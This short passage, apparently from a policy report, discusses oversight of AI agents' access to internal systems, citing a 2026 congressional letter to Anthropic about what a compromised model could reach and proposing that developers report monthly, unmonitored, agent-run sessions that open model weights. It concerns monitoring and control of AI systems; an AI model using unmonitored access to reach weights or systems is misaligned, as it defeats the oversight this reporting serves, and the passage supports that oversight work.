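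Outsiders have started to ask about agents' access as well as people's. In a 2026 letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A developer could answer this for the weights by reporting how many sessions opened them each month, whether a person or an agent ran each session, and how many had no monitoring.
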